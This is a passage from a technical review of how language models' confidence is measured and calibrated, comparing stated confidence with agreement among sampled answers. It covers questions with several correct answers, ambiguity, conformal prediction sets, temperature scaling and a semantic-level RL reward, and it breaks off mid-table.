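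Refusals may also have contributed. Wei and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 35% of SimpleQA in 2024, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), which reuses SimpleQA's confidence prompt, reports that models state high confidence in wrong answers but almost always state near-zero confidence when they refuse or admit they don't know. Under semantic confidence, a consistent refusal counts as a confident wrong answer. If Claude Opus 4.6 declined a fifth of the questions every time, and the judge grouped the refusals together, the refusals would add about 0.20 to its sampled error but almost nothing to its stated error. Counting the refusals among Claude's largest classes would show how much of the difference is due to refusals.

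Claude's stated confidence also did well on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scores commercial models alongside a human tester, who had the lowest ECE. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 with 76% accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.344 with 55%. The two models rank in the same order as in the stated-confidence column above, but Claude's error is far smaller than its 0.456 on HLE. A low error on one benchmark therefore doesn't mean that users can trust the same model's percentages on harder questions.

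Two details of Wang and colleagues' method affect the stated confidence figures. They counted a missing percentage as 100%, so if a quarter of a model's answers lacked one and the rest averaged 60%, the recorded confidence would be 70%. They also averaged over all 50 answers, including minority answers. If a model answers "Canberra" 30 times at 90% and "Sydney" 20 times at 60%, its stated confidence is 78%, although its confidence in its main answer was 90%. For an overconfident model, counting missing percentages as 100% raises the error, and averaging over all answers usually lowers it.

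Claude was an exception on PopQA, but its figures there come from 499 questions, compared with about 1,900 to 2,000 for the other models, and the selection of questions may also have differed.

### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

A good measure of confidence should stay the same when only the wording changes, and should usually change when the answer does. Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence methods in this way, on four sets of factual questions and 11 models from 7 billion parameters upwards. They defined three scores:

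- **Robustness** measures what happens when the instruction changes, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". It is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across ten wordings, leaving out those that led to a different answer.
- **Stability** is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence among sampled answers with the same meaning.
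- **Sensitivity** compares answers in the largest and smallest semantic classes. It is the average difference in confidence between the two classes, minus the average difference within the largest class, ignoring the sign of the result.

The table gives the averages over all models on PopQA for four of the methods. P(IK) is a small classifier that predicts from the question alone whether the model knows the answer.

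| Method | ECE | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence barely changes when either the prompt or the answer changes. A model that always writes "95%" would have perfect robustness and stability, so high scores on those two are not reassuring by themselves. More worryingly, stated confidence is hardly more sensitive when the two answers differ in correctness. Its average sensitivity was 0.084 when both answers were right or both were wrong, and 0.089 when only one was right. The average sensitivity of P(True) rose from 0.231 to 0.347.

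High sensitivity is not always good, because the score does not depend on which answer gets the higher confidence. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. It stated a confidence of 1.00 in "Convex" and 0.00 in the right answer, "Concave", which gave it the maximum sensitivity of 1 on that question.

Stated confidence varied much more in some cases than the averages suggest. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings of the instruction, but its stated confidence was 1.00 for five wordings and 0.00 for the other five. Changing how the prompt asks for the confidence had a larger average effect than changing how it asks for the answer. Xia and colleagues tried seven versions of the confidence request, including a percentage, a score from 0 to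 10 and a list of phrases such as "Highly Likely". Robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, meaning the typical spread rose from 1.4 to 8.7 percentage points.

GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the study, followed the same pattern. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.258 and a sensitivity of 0.109, about half that of P(True). Only five of the ten methods could run on it because OpenAI's service returns at most the top 20 token probabilities.

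The study leaves out sampling methods because its scores already require several answers, so it can't show whether agreement among sampled answers would do better. Part of the result follows from the definition, since all phrasings in a class share one semantic confidence and stability is therefore perfect if the judge sorts them correctly. Sensitivity is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if seven of ten answers fall in one class and three in another, but it is zero if five fall in each, even if only one class is right.

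The robustness of sampling is more doubtful. On PopQA, only 64% of the wordings gave an answer equivalent to the default prompt's, compared with 88% on TriviaQA. Fifty samples from one prompt would miss this variation, and could all agree on an answer that would change if the instruction were worded slightly differently.

### Printed numbers and grouped probabilities

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) also found that grouping answers by meaning gives better probabilities than a model's stated confidence. In the paper's medical illustration, one prompt gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while an equivalent prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total probability of an urgent case stays at 0.60.

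Unlike semantic confidence, the method then uses held-out cases to learn how to convert grouped probabilities into probabilities of the real states, so the 0.60 might become 0.51. This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to grouping alone, and a fair comparison would recalibrate the stated confidences on the same cases. Dixon also warns that uncertainty about words is not the same as uncertainty about the state they describe.

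The experiments tested two models on market text compiled from Federal Reserve data and on simulations with known probabilities. Paraphrasing the evidence changed the estimates little, but reordering it still affected them. The researcher must list the possible states in advance and have access to token probabilities. The result therefore supports the case for sampling in principle, but it provides little evidence about open-ended questions put to a service that hides its probabilities.

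### What reasoning can add to stated confidence

The best evidence for stated confidence comes from models trained to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same four 32-billion-parameter models. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models were better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The table shows results for three of the pairs on two trivia sets.

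| Model | Reasoning | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | NonambigQA: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | No | 72% | 0.129 | 52% | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Yes | 73% | 0.042 | 49% | 0.195 |
| GLM-4 | No | 81% | 0.084 | 64% | 0.246 |
| GLM-Z1 | Yes | 82% | 0.029 | 57% | 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | No | 72% | 0.130 | 51% | 0.302 |
| EXAONE-Deep | Yes | 69% | 0.104 | 45% | 0.288 |

Higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement, because several of the reasoning models were less accurate. (The results for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical in every column of both main tables. One set is probably a copying error, which puts up to six of the 36 comparisons in doubt.)

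Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence. In one case, the answer was always "Cleisthenes", but the confidence fell when Pericles appeared in the reasoning as an alternative and rose again when he was ruled out. Across questions, calibration improved as the reasoning went on, and removing the passages with alternatives or backtracking made it worse.

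*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which can take account of a particular chain and answer. Sampled agreement can't use information about how a particular chain reached its answer. If one chain reaches 72 and checks it by another method, while a second chain guesses 72, both answers belong to the same class and have the same semantic confidence, but their stated confidences can differ.

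Other studies are less encouraging. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that asking for more reasoning further inflated stated confidence, and warns that stated confidence may reflect how fluent the preceding text is. This may be compatible with the findings of Yoon and colleagues, because the two studies tested different kinds of reasoning. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* used prompts to vary the amount of reasoning, with a "light" setting of two or three sentences, whereas Yoon and colleagues tested models trained to explore alternatives and correct themselves. The non-reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested did not become reliably better calibrated as their chains progressed, and some became worse. In *ConfidenceBench*, the reasoning setting made little difference to GPT-5, whose ECE was 0.078 at low effort, 0.067 at standard and 0.076 at high. These differences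 were smaller than the run-to-run variation.

It is also unclear whether stated confidence draws on the model's internal uncertainty at all. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests of seven frontier models in which stated confidence failed a validity scale every time. It also cites a finding that the internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence point in unrelated directions, so one could change without the other.

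### The cost of sampling

Sampling 50 answers costs about 50 times as much as sampling one, plus the cost of a judge to group them. Wang and colleagues' comparison required nearly two million answers. A stated confidence adds only a few tokens to an answer the user already wants. Sampling ten answers instead of 50 reduces the cost but more than doubles the sampling noise in each confidence estimate.

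More samples reduce that noise, but they don't help if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A reasoning model's stated confidence might still reflect doubt about such an answer, but it gives no warning if the model nearly always writes "95%".

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with stated confidence for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions, and neither was better on every measure. Agreement had a higher rank correlation with correctness (0.31 versus 0.21), but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to keep (an average error rate across cut-offs of 0.30 versus 0.44). Combining the two gave the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.13. With only 50 questions, all these differences are within wide margins of error. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the model was almost never right and gave a readable confidence on only 3 of 50 problems.

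For the commercial models tested so far, agreement among sampled answers is usually better calibrated than stated confidence, but this advantage may not hold for models that reason at length before stating a confidence. Testing this would require running both measures on the same reasoning models and questions, with refusals counted separately. Until then, a sensible way to limit cost is to ask for a stated confidence first and treat a low one as a warning, since these models rarely understate their confidence. Repeated sampling is more useful when the stated confidence is high and a mistake would be serious, because disagreement among the samples would reveal uncertainty missing from the stated percentage.

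## Questions with several correct answers

Suppose someone asks a model to name a Nordic capital, and it answers Copenhagen, Helsinki, Oslo, Reykjavik or Stockholm with a probability of 0.2 each. Its semantic confidence is 0.2, but every answer is right, so it looks underconfident by 80 percentage points.

Whether the model is miscalibrated depends on what the test counts as right and on the sorting rule B.

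| Rule B | What counts as right | Confidence | Accuracy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each capital is its own class | Matching one valid capital drawn at random | 0.2 | 20% | Calibrated |
| Each capital is its own class | Naming any valid capital | 0.2 | 100% | Underconfident |
| All valid capitals share one class | Matching the reference's class | 1.0 | 100% | Calibrated |

The first row follows the definition of Nakkiran and colleagues, which compares the top class with a reference drawn from $D$. If the reference is equally likely to be any of the five capitals, then whichever one the tie-breaking rule picks as $k^*$,

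$$\Pr[B_x(y) = k^*] = \tfrac{1}{5} = \pi_x(k^*).$$

A test set usually has one fixed reference per question, so the 20% would appear only over many questions of this kind.

The theory of pretraining also supports the first row, because it says that confidence depends on what the training texts contain. If 40% of writers who name a Nordic capital choose Stockholm, a well-trained base model gives Stockholm a probability of about 0.4. This is the chance that the answer matches a writer's choice, which can be far below the chance that the answer is correct.

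The second row is closer to what a user wants to know, but it doesn't fit the definition. In that row, the top class $k^*$ is correct if it belongs to a set of valid classes, while the definition allows only one reference class per question.

The third row fits the definition again by changing B, which builds the answer key into B. That is acceptable for marking a finished test, but a deployed system has no key and can't compute this confidence. The rule also favours right answers. Suppose a model gives each of the five Nordic capitals a probability of 0.08, Gothenburg 0.35 and Bergen 0.25. Its most common answer is Gothenburg, which is wrong. Merging the capitals gives them 0.40 together, so the model now counts as right.

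### Agreement falls while accuracy rises

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on real models in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. (They are a different group from the one behind Sem-ECE.) Their dataset, MACE, has 12,000 questions in six domains: awards, political offices, regions, mathematics, rivers and languages. Each domain has 500 questions each with one, two, four and six valid answers.

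The questions all follow the pattern "Name one X that satisfies Y", and the researchers change the number of valid answers by changing the condition. For example, widening the range of years in a question about an award makes more winners valid answers. Ten annotators checked the underlying facts, partly to make sure the lists of valid answers were complete, since a correct answer missing from a list would be marked wrong.

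The tests covered nine post-trained models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, two of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's results in percent, with the gap between confidence and accuracy in brackets.

| Valid answers | Accuracy | Agreement among 20 samples | P(True) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 (+3.3) | 79.2 (+31.2) | 94.8 (+46.8) |
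| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 (−6.5) | 79.0 (+23.6) | 94.7 (+39.3) |
| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 (−19.7) | 76.8 (+16.9) | 93.1 (+33.2) |
| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 (−25.8) | 75.4 (+13.7) | 92.3 (+30.6) |

Average agreement nearly matches accuracy when a question has one valid answer, but is 26 points below it when there are six. The comparison is approximate because the accuracy is for a single greedy answer, not the largest class. Wang, Ni and colleagues don't report calibration errors, but ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average agreement and accuracy, so against this accuracy it is at least 0.26 for questions with six answers.

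P(True) and stated confidence also fall slightly, but both start far too high, so the rise in accuracy narrows the gaps between them and accuracy. The smaller gaps are a coincidence of two errors, so they are no reason to prefer these measures.

Agreement fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model when questions had six valid answers instead of one, but by only 6 points for the 8-billion one. Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to how many valid answers each model knows, because a model that can recall only one winner of a prize can't alternate between several. Size doesn't fully explain the drop, though, since DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than either Llama model and its agreement fell by 8 points, from 81% to 73%. Post-training may have made it favour one answer, in which case its answers would vary little however many valid ones it knew.

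Calibration is harder to correct for a mixture of question types than for any one type, because an agreement of 0.4 can mean either that the model is uncertain about a single answer or that it can produce several correct ones. No curve that converts agreement into accuracy can separate the two cases.

### Adding up the clusters

Semantic Confidence Aggregation (SCA), the remedy that Wang, Ni and colleagues propose, adds up the probabilities of all the clusters that exceed a threshold $\tau$, instead of taking the largest. The score of a cluster $C$ is the total string probability of the sampled answers in it:

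$$P(C) = \sum_{s \in C} p(s), \qquad \text{SCA} = \sum_{C:\, P(C) > \tau} P(C).$$

Repeated answers count each time, so the total can exceed 1. On single-answer questions, SCA separated the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's right answers from its wrong ones about as well as agreement did, with an AUROC of 0.805 against 0.802. On the full mixture of questions with one, two, four and six correct answers, both methods did worse, but SCA dropped less, to 0.767 against 0.753 for agreement.

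These gains weren't universal. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, P(True) scored 0.770 on the mixture and SCA scored 0.738. With the large Llama model, agreement scored 0.780 on 500 single-answer questions from Natural Questions and SCA scored 0.756.

The threshold made almost no difference, and $\tau = 0$ worked about as well as a tuned value. With no threshold, the clusters drop out of the formula and SCA becomes a sum over samples. At temperature 1, a string with probability $p(s)$ comes up with that probability and then adds $p(s)$ to the total, so the expected score from 20 samples is

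$$20 \sum_s p(s)^2.$$

The sum is the probability that two independent answers match word for word. SCA without a threshold therefore measures agreement between strings, so five phrasings of one answer get the same score as five different answers. The next table applies the formula to invented cases in which each answer has only one phrasing.

| The model's answers | Single draws that are right | Largest class | Expected SCA score |
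|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer every time | 100% | 1.0 | 20 |
| Five Nordic capitals at 0.2 each | 100% | 0.2 | 4 |
| Canberra at 0.5 and Sydney at 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 10 |
| One right name at 0.2 and eighty wrong names at 0.01 each | 20% | 0.2 | 0.96 |

The models in the second and fourth rows both have a semantic confidence of 0.2, but SCA gives the one that knows five capitals about four times the score of the one that is mostly guessing. SCA helps when wrong answers are scattered and each has a low probability.

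SCA fails when a wrong cluster is large. Sydney's cluster has an expected score of 5, so it passes any threshold near 0.05, the value tuned for this Llama model. SCA then adds Sydney's probability to Canberra's, and a model that is wrong half the time scores 10, while the model that is always right about Nordic capitals scores 4. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because each Nordic capital's cluster has an expected score of only 0.8 and would fall below it long before Sydney's.

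Wang, Ni and colleagues also tried adding up the clusters' shares of the samples, which is closer to semantic confidence. With no threshold, the shares add up to 1, so every question gets the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. With a tuned threshold of 0.25, this version scored 0.730 on the mixture, below the 0.753 for taking the largest share. It would discard all five Nordic capitals, which have shares of 0.2 each, and give Canberra and Sydney together the maximum score.

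SCA thus improves ranking modestly. Its scores run up to 20 and aren't probabilities, so no one can check its calibration without first fitting a conversion to probabilities. Adding clusters also doesn't show which of them are valid. P(True) evaluates whether one particular answer is valid, which may be why it barely depends on how many others exist. However, it ranked the large Llama model's answers less well than SCA did.

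### Ambiguous wording

South Africa has three capitals, Pretoria (executive), Cape Town (legislative) and Bloemfontein (judicial). A model that knows this may still divide its answers among the three cities when asked for the capital, and it can resolve the ambiguity by asking which one the user meant.

Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, uses this example to introduce a method that tries to tell ambiguity from ignorance. The model first writes five clarified versions of the question and then answers each one ten times. If $p^{(i)}$ is the distribution over semantic clusters for clarification $i$, and $\bar p$ is the distribution for all 50 answers together, then

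$$\text{ambiguity} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} H\big(p^{(i)}\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy. The subtracted term, the average spread within a clarification, serves as the measure of ignorance. (The main experiments use a related entropy that also takes account of how similar the answers are.)

Suppose there are three clarifications, one for each branch of government. If the model always gives the right city for each, the pooled entropy is $\log 3 = 1.10$ and the entropy within each clarification is 0, so all 1.10 counts as ambiguity. If it guesses evenly among the three cities whatever the clarification, the pooled entropy and the entropy within each clarification are both 1.10, so all of it counts as ignorance.

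Separating ambiguity from ignorance leaves out a third source of spread in a model's answers, the freedom to choose among valid ones. "Name a Nordic capital" is clear, so a faithful clarification only rewords it, and the model still spreads its answers over five cities for each rewording. The method would count that spread as ignorance.

There is some evidence that clarification works as intended. *MAQA*, *AmbigQA* and similar datasets label questions by how many answers they have, but those labels may not match which questions are ambiguous to a particular model. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tested its own labels by clarifying the questions. Uncertainty fell most where the labels attributed it to ambiguity and least where they attributed it to a gap in knowledge. Azizi's measure did less well against human labels, with an AUROC between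 0.53 and 0.63 for identifying ambiguous questions, where 0.5 is chance.

One reason may be that ambiguity often produces no spread in a model's answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, using 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers, and one made ambiguous by removing a crucial detail. Having several valid answers raised the measured uncertainty, as in MACE, but on the ambiguous questions it stayed below the level for wrong answers. The models almost never asked for clarification and tended to settle on one reading.

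A model that always answers "Pretoria" when asked for the capital of South Africa has a semantic confidence of 1. If the reference answers are split evenly among the country's three capitals, the model is scored as correct only a third of the time, which makes it badly overconfident. Ambiguity can therefore shift the measured error in either direction, depending on whether the model alternates between readings or commits to one. *MAQA* (2024) had already found that having several valid answers impaired uncertainty measures more than ambiguous wording did, which fits this account.

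Clarification could expose the hidden readings, but only if the model writes clarifications that cover them and knows the answer to each. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues against using answers to measure ambiguity for this reason. A model that knows only Pretoria as South Africa's capital will give that answer under every clarification, so the measured ambiguity will be zero even though the question has three readings. Comparing the interpretations directly avoids that problem, and the model doesn't have to answer each one.

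### Sets of answers with a coverage guarantee

When several classes are plausible, a system can return a set of them instead of choosing one. Conformal prediction determines how large the set must be to contain the reference answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. It doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, because it uses questions with known answers to fit the cut-off for including a class.

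In Azizi's version, the software orders the clusters from largest to smallest. The score for each calibration question is the total share of the clusters ahead of the one that matches the reference. It is 0 if the largest cluster matches and 1 if no cluster does. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the set contains every cluster for which the total share ahead of it is no more than the cut-off.

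With a cut-off of 0.5, the Nordic set would contain three capitals, since the shares ranked ahead of them total 0, 0.2 and 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.8, it would contain all five. The 90% guarantee is an average over questions like those used for calibration, so coverage for Nordic capitals may be lower. The guarantee also applies only to the one reference answer on file. If any valid capital counted, a set of one would be enough.

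Azizi multiplies the cut-off by a weight that grows with measured ambiguity and ignorance, so that uncertain questions get larger sets of clusters. The separate weight on ignorance changed little, as the sets averaged about 2.2 clusters with or without it.

The larger difficulty was that a set can contain only answers the model has produced. If none of the 50 samples matches the reference, the set will not contain it at any cut-off. Across 78 evaluations, the sets contained the reference on an average of 65% of questions, far below the 90% target. For a small Gemma model on SimpleQA, the figure was 21%, the same as the share of questions on which at least one sample matched the reference.

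The 90% guarantee can therefore hold only for questions where the reference is among the samples, which can't be known in advance. Azizi trained a classifier to predict these questions from the question alone, which raised coverage to 74% on the questions it selected. Letting the system abstain, based on a separate detector that used the samples, brought coverage to 92%, but the system abstained on 46% of questions. The 92% figure counts an abstention as a success whenever the reference was missing from the samples.

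### Long answers

There are many accurate ways to write a biography, so the problem of several valid answers is especially severe here. Fifty sampled biographies will rarely agree on every detail, so each may form its own class, with a confidence of 0.02. Marking the whole text right or wrong is hardly more useful. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, it has only a 36% chance of containing no errors, and the reader can't tell from that figure which claims to check.

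To calibrate claim by claim, the software splits the text into claims, estimates a confidence for each, and checks whether the claims with a confidence of 0.9 are true 90% of the time. The Nordic problem returns if the confidence is the share of sampled biographies that contain the claim, because a true but minor fact may appear in only 3 of 50. If one other biography contradicts the fact and 46 don't mention it, its share is 0.06 of all the samples but 0.75 of those that address it. If the software instead asks the model a short question with one answer about each claim, such as the year of a particular award, the confidence no longer depends on which facts a biography includes.

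## Methods for improving semantic calibration

Post-trained models are usually overconfident because their training rewards concentrated answers. Researchers have tried to correct this by changing how answers are sampled, how the model is trained, or how confidence is computed from the answers. The results also provide evidence about the cause. For example, if changing the temperature removes most of the error, the model's probabilities were mainly too concentrated overall.

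### One temperature for every token

Temperature scaling is an old method for correcting overconfident classifiers. A developer fits a single temperature on held-out examples. The temperature changes the classifier's confidence but not its top category, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

When a model generates free text, temperature acts on tokens rather than classes, so raising it can change the most likely class. Suppose a model can give four answers about the capital of Australia, and the first token of each answer determines the rest. A temperature of 2 then takes the square root of each answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1.

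| Answer | Temperature 1 | Square root | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| "Canberra" | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| "It's Canberra." | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

At the higher temperature, Canberra's total probability rises from 0.36 to 0.56. "Sydney" is still the most likely string, but Canberra is now the most likely meaning. If each city had only one phrasing, Canberra would have risen to only 0.43 and remained less likely than Sydney. Raising the temperature therefore shifts probability toward meanings with several phrasings. It also raises the probability of the thousands of tokens that make no sense at that point, which limits how high the temperature can be set.

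Lamb and colleagues (AISTATS 2026) fitted temperatures to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B. All three models are instruction-tuned, although the paper calls the versions without temperature adjustment "base". The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, and the SQuAD prompts included a passage containing the answer. For each dataset, they used about 60,000 questions to fit the temperature, 2,000 to choose settings and 2,000 for testing.

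The fit compares the model's next-token probabilities with the tokens of the reference answer. One option is ordinary cross-entropy. The other is selective smoothing, a loss from a 2024 paper by Xie and colleagues, which treats right and wrong predictions differently:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\,\log p(y_t) & \text{if the model's top token is } y_t,\\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{|V|}\displaystyle\sum_{v \in V} \log p(v) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

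Here $y_t$ is the reference token, $V$ is the vocabulary and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. When the top token is correct, the loss encourages a higher probability for it. When the top token is wrong, the loss encourages spreading the probability evenly over the vocabulary and treats the correct token like any other.

Unlike cross-entropy, this loss is not generally lowest at the true probabilities. Suppose the top token is right 80% of the time and the model could give its tokens any probabilities. With a large vocabulary, the loss would be lowest when the top token's probability was about 0.92 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and 0.57 at $\alpha = 0.75$, so $\alpha$ controls how confident the model becomes. Lamb and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$, along with cross-entropy, and kept the version with the best Brier score on the 2,000 validation questions. The choice of temperature therefore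 depended on whether whole answers were right, although the fitting itself used only tokens.

### Seven ways to score a cluster

Lamb and colleagues sample ten answers per question, cluster them with an entailment classifier, score each cluster, and rescale the scores to sum to 1 to get confidences. They compare seven methods of scoring a cluster, five of them new. The last column of the table shows what each method gives for an invented example in which seven answers are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney", each with a length-normalised likelihood of 0.8.

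| Measure | Score of a cluster before rescaling | Confidence in Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| E-SC (empirical) | Number of answers | 0.70 |
| L-SC (likelihood) | Sum of the answers' likelihoods | 0.70 |
| ML-SC (mean likelihood) | Average of the likelihoods | 0.50 |
| IC-SC (internal consistency) | Sum of the likelihoods × $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the likelihoods within the cluster | 0.50 |
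| B-SC (Bayesian) | Share of answers × product of the likelihoods | 0.49 |
| T-SC (tempered) | B-SC's score to the power $1/\alpha$, here 2 | 0.48 |
| G-SC (Gibbs) | Share of answers × product of the likelihoods to the power $\alpha$, here 0.5 | 0.60 |

Only E-SC matches the definition of semantic confidence used here. The B in B-SC stands for "Bayesian" and is unrelated to the collapsing function $B$.

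The product in B-SC shrinks with every answer added to a cluster, so a large cluster can score lower than a small one. In the example, Sydney gets the highest B-SC score. This may be why Lamb and colleagues found lower accuracy on Natural Questions when they used B-SC or G-SC to choose the answer. The entropy penalty in IC-SC is largest when a cluster's answers are equally likely, although the paper presents it as a penalty on clusters whose answers differ in likelihood. For seven equally likely answers, $e^{-H}$ is 1/7, which cancels the size of the cluster and leaves the average likelihood.

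### What the fitted temperatures changed

The next table gives the results for E-SC. The error is adaptive calibration error, a version of ECE in which every bin holds the same number of questions.

| Question set | Model | Fitted temperature | Error at fixed temperature, labelled 1.0 | Error at fixed temperature, labelled 0.5 | Error at fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama | 1.26 | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 |
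| | Qwen | 1.80 | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| | Ministral | 1.18 | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 |
| Natural Questions | Llama | 2.00 | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 |
| | Qwen | 2.41 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| | Ministral | 1.70 | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| SQuAD | Llama | 1.38 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| | Qwen | 1.75 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| | Ministral | 1.09 | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 |

The labels on the two fixed temperatures are probably swapped. On Natural Questions, for example, the best temperatures are well above 1, so a temperature of 0.5 should give higher errors than 1.0, yet the column labelled 0.5 has far lower errors. On TriviaQA, Ministral's fitted temperature was exactly 1.00 for five of the other measures, and for four of those five its calibration error is almost identical to the one labelled 0.5. If the labels are swapped, the column labelled 0.5 shows the unadjusted models and is the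 fairer comparison.

Compared with that column, the fitted temperature reduced the error in five of the six cases without a passage, and on Natural Questions it removed between a third and two thirds of the error. A single temperature for all questions can do this only if much of the overconfidence comes from answer distributions that are generally too concentrated. This does not explain all of the error, because Qwen still had an error of 0.155 on Natural Questions with the fitted temperature.

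On SQuAD, the fitted temperature made calibration slightly worse for all three models. It raised Llama's Brier score from 0.056 to 0.067, for example. The models answer about 95% of those questions correctly, so a higher temperature can easily make them underconfident. The selection procedure could not prevent this because it chose only among fitted temperatures, with no option to leave the model unchanged.

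Scaling also usually improved the separation of right from wrong answers. Llama's AUROC on SQuAD rose from 0.737 to 0.804, and Qwen's from 0.618 to 0.726, again with the column labelled 0.5 as the baseline. The exceptions were on Natural Questions, where Ministral's AUROC fell from 0.748 to 0.728. Semantic entropy also ranked Qwen's answers better after scaling, rising from 0.834 to 0.853 on TriviaQA. Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 was best for ranking, but they used OPT, a base model. Post-training has already concentrated the probabilities of these newer models, which may be why they benefit from raising the temperature instead.

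Lamb and colleagues also tried two more flexible methods. Platt scaling multiplies each vocabulary item's score by its own factor and adds an offset, and adaptive temperature scaling uses a small network to choose a temperature for each position. Neither did as well overall as a single temperature. They argue that a single temperature can't overfit to filler words, whereas the adaptive method reached almost zero training loss and still calibrated meanings poorly. This explanation is plausible for the adaptive method but less convincing for Platt scaling, which may have had too little training. Its results barely differ from the unadjusted model's, and its learning rate was a tenth of the one used for the single temperature.

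The software graded leniently, counting a question as correct if any of up to four answers from the largest cluster matched the reference. When a cluster wrongly mixes two meanings, this rule raises the measured accuracy and hides some overconfidence. In a check of 100 questions, the clustering was correct for 94, and most of the errors were refusals that the classifier had put into separate clusters.

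### Rewarding agreement among right answers

A fitted temperature leaves the model's weights unchanged. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-Level Reward*, instead train the model with reinforcement learning so that its right answers agree with one another and its wrong ones don't. For each question, the model writes $K = 8$ answers. If $a_j$ is 1 when answer $j$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, and $J_{ji}$ is 1 when answers $j$ and $i$ have the same meaning, then the reward for answer $j$ is

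$$r_j = a_j - \frac{\lambda}{K-1}\sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{CE}(J_{ji},\, a_j).$$

The cross-entropy CE is zero when its two arguments match. When they don't, it is infinite by definition, so an implementation has to cap it at a large finite value. A right answer loses reward for every other answer that disagrees with it, and a wrong answer loses reward for every other answer that repeats it. The weight $\lambda$ starts small and grows during training.

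The first term is essential because the agreement term penalises right answers more than wrong ones whenever a group contains both. Suppose five of the eight answers are Canberra and three are Sydney. Each Canberra answer is penalised for disagreeing with three others, while each Sydney answer is penalised for matching only two. In general, with $w$ wrong answers, a right answer gets $w$ penalties and a wrong one gets at most $w - 1$. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the answers to one question with each other, so the agreement term alone would favour the wrong ones. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when they trained on that term alone, although the AUROC became very high. A related problem, according to their analysis, is that a model with few right answers can earn this reward just by making all its answers different.

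The agreement term also has a different target from semantic calibration. It pushes agreement towards 1 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, whereas a calibrated model that can't tell which of two answers is right should split its responses between them. The form of the reward therefore doesn't imply better calibration, and any improvement is an experimental finding.

Yu and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one source. They tested the models on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and three datasets not used in training: TriviaQA, MS MARCO and NQ-Open. The right half of the table shows results averaged over those three datasets.

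| Model | Reward used in training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unseen sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No further training | 18.0% | 0.182 | 0.767 | 53.5% | 0.082 | 0.747 |
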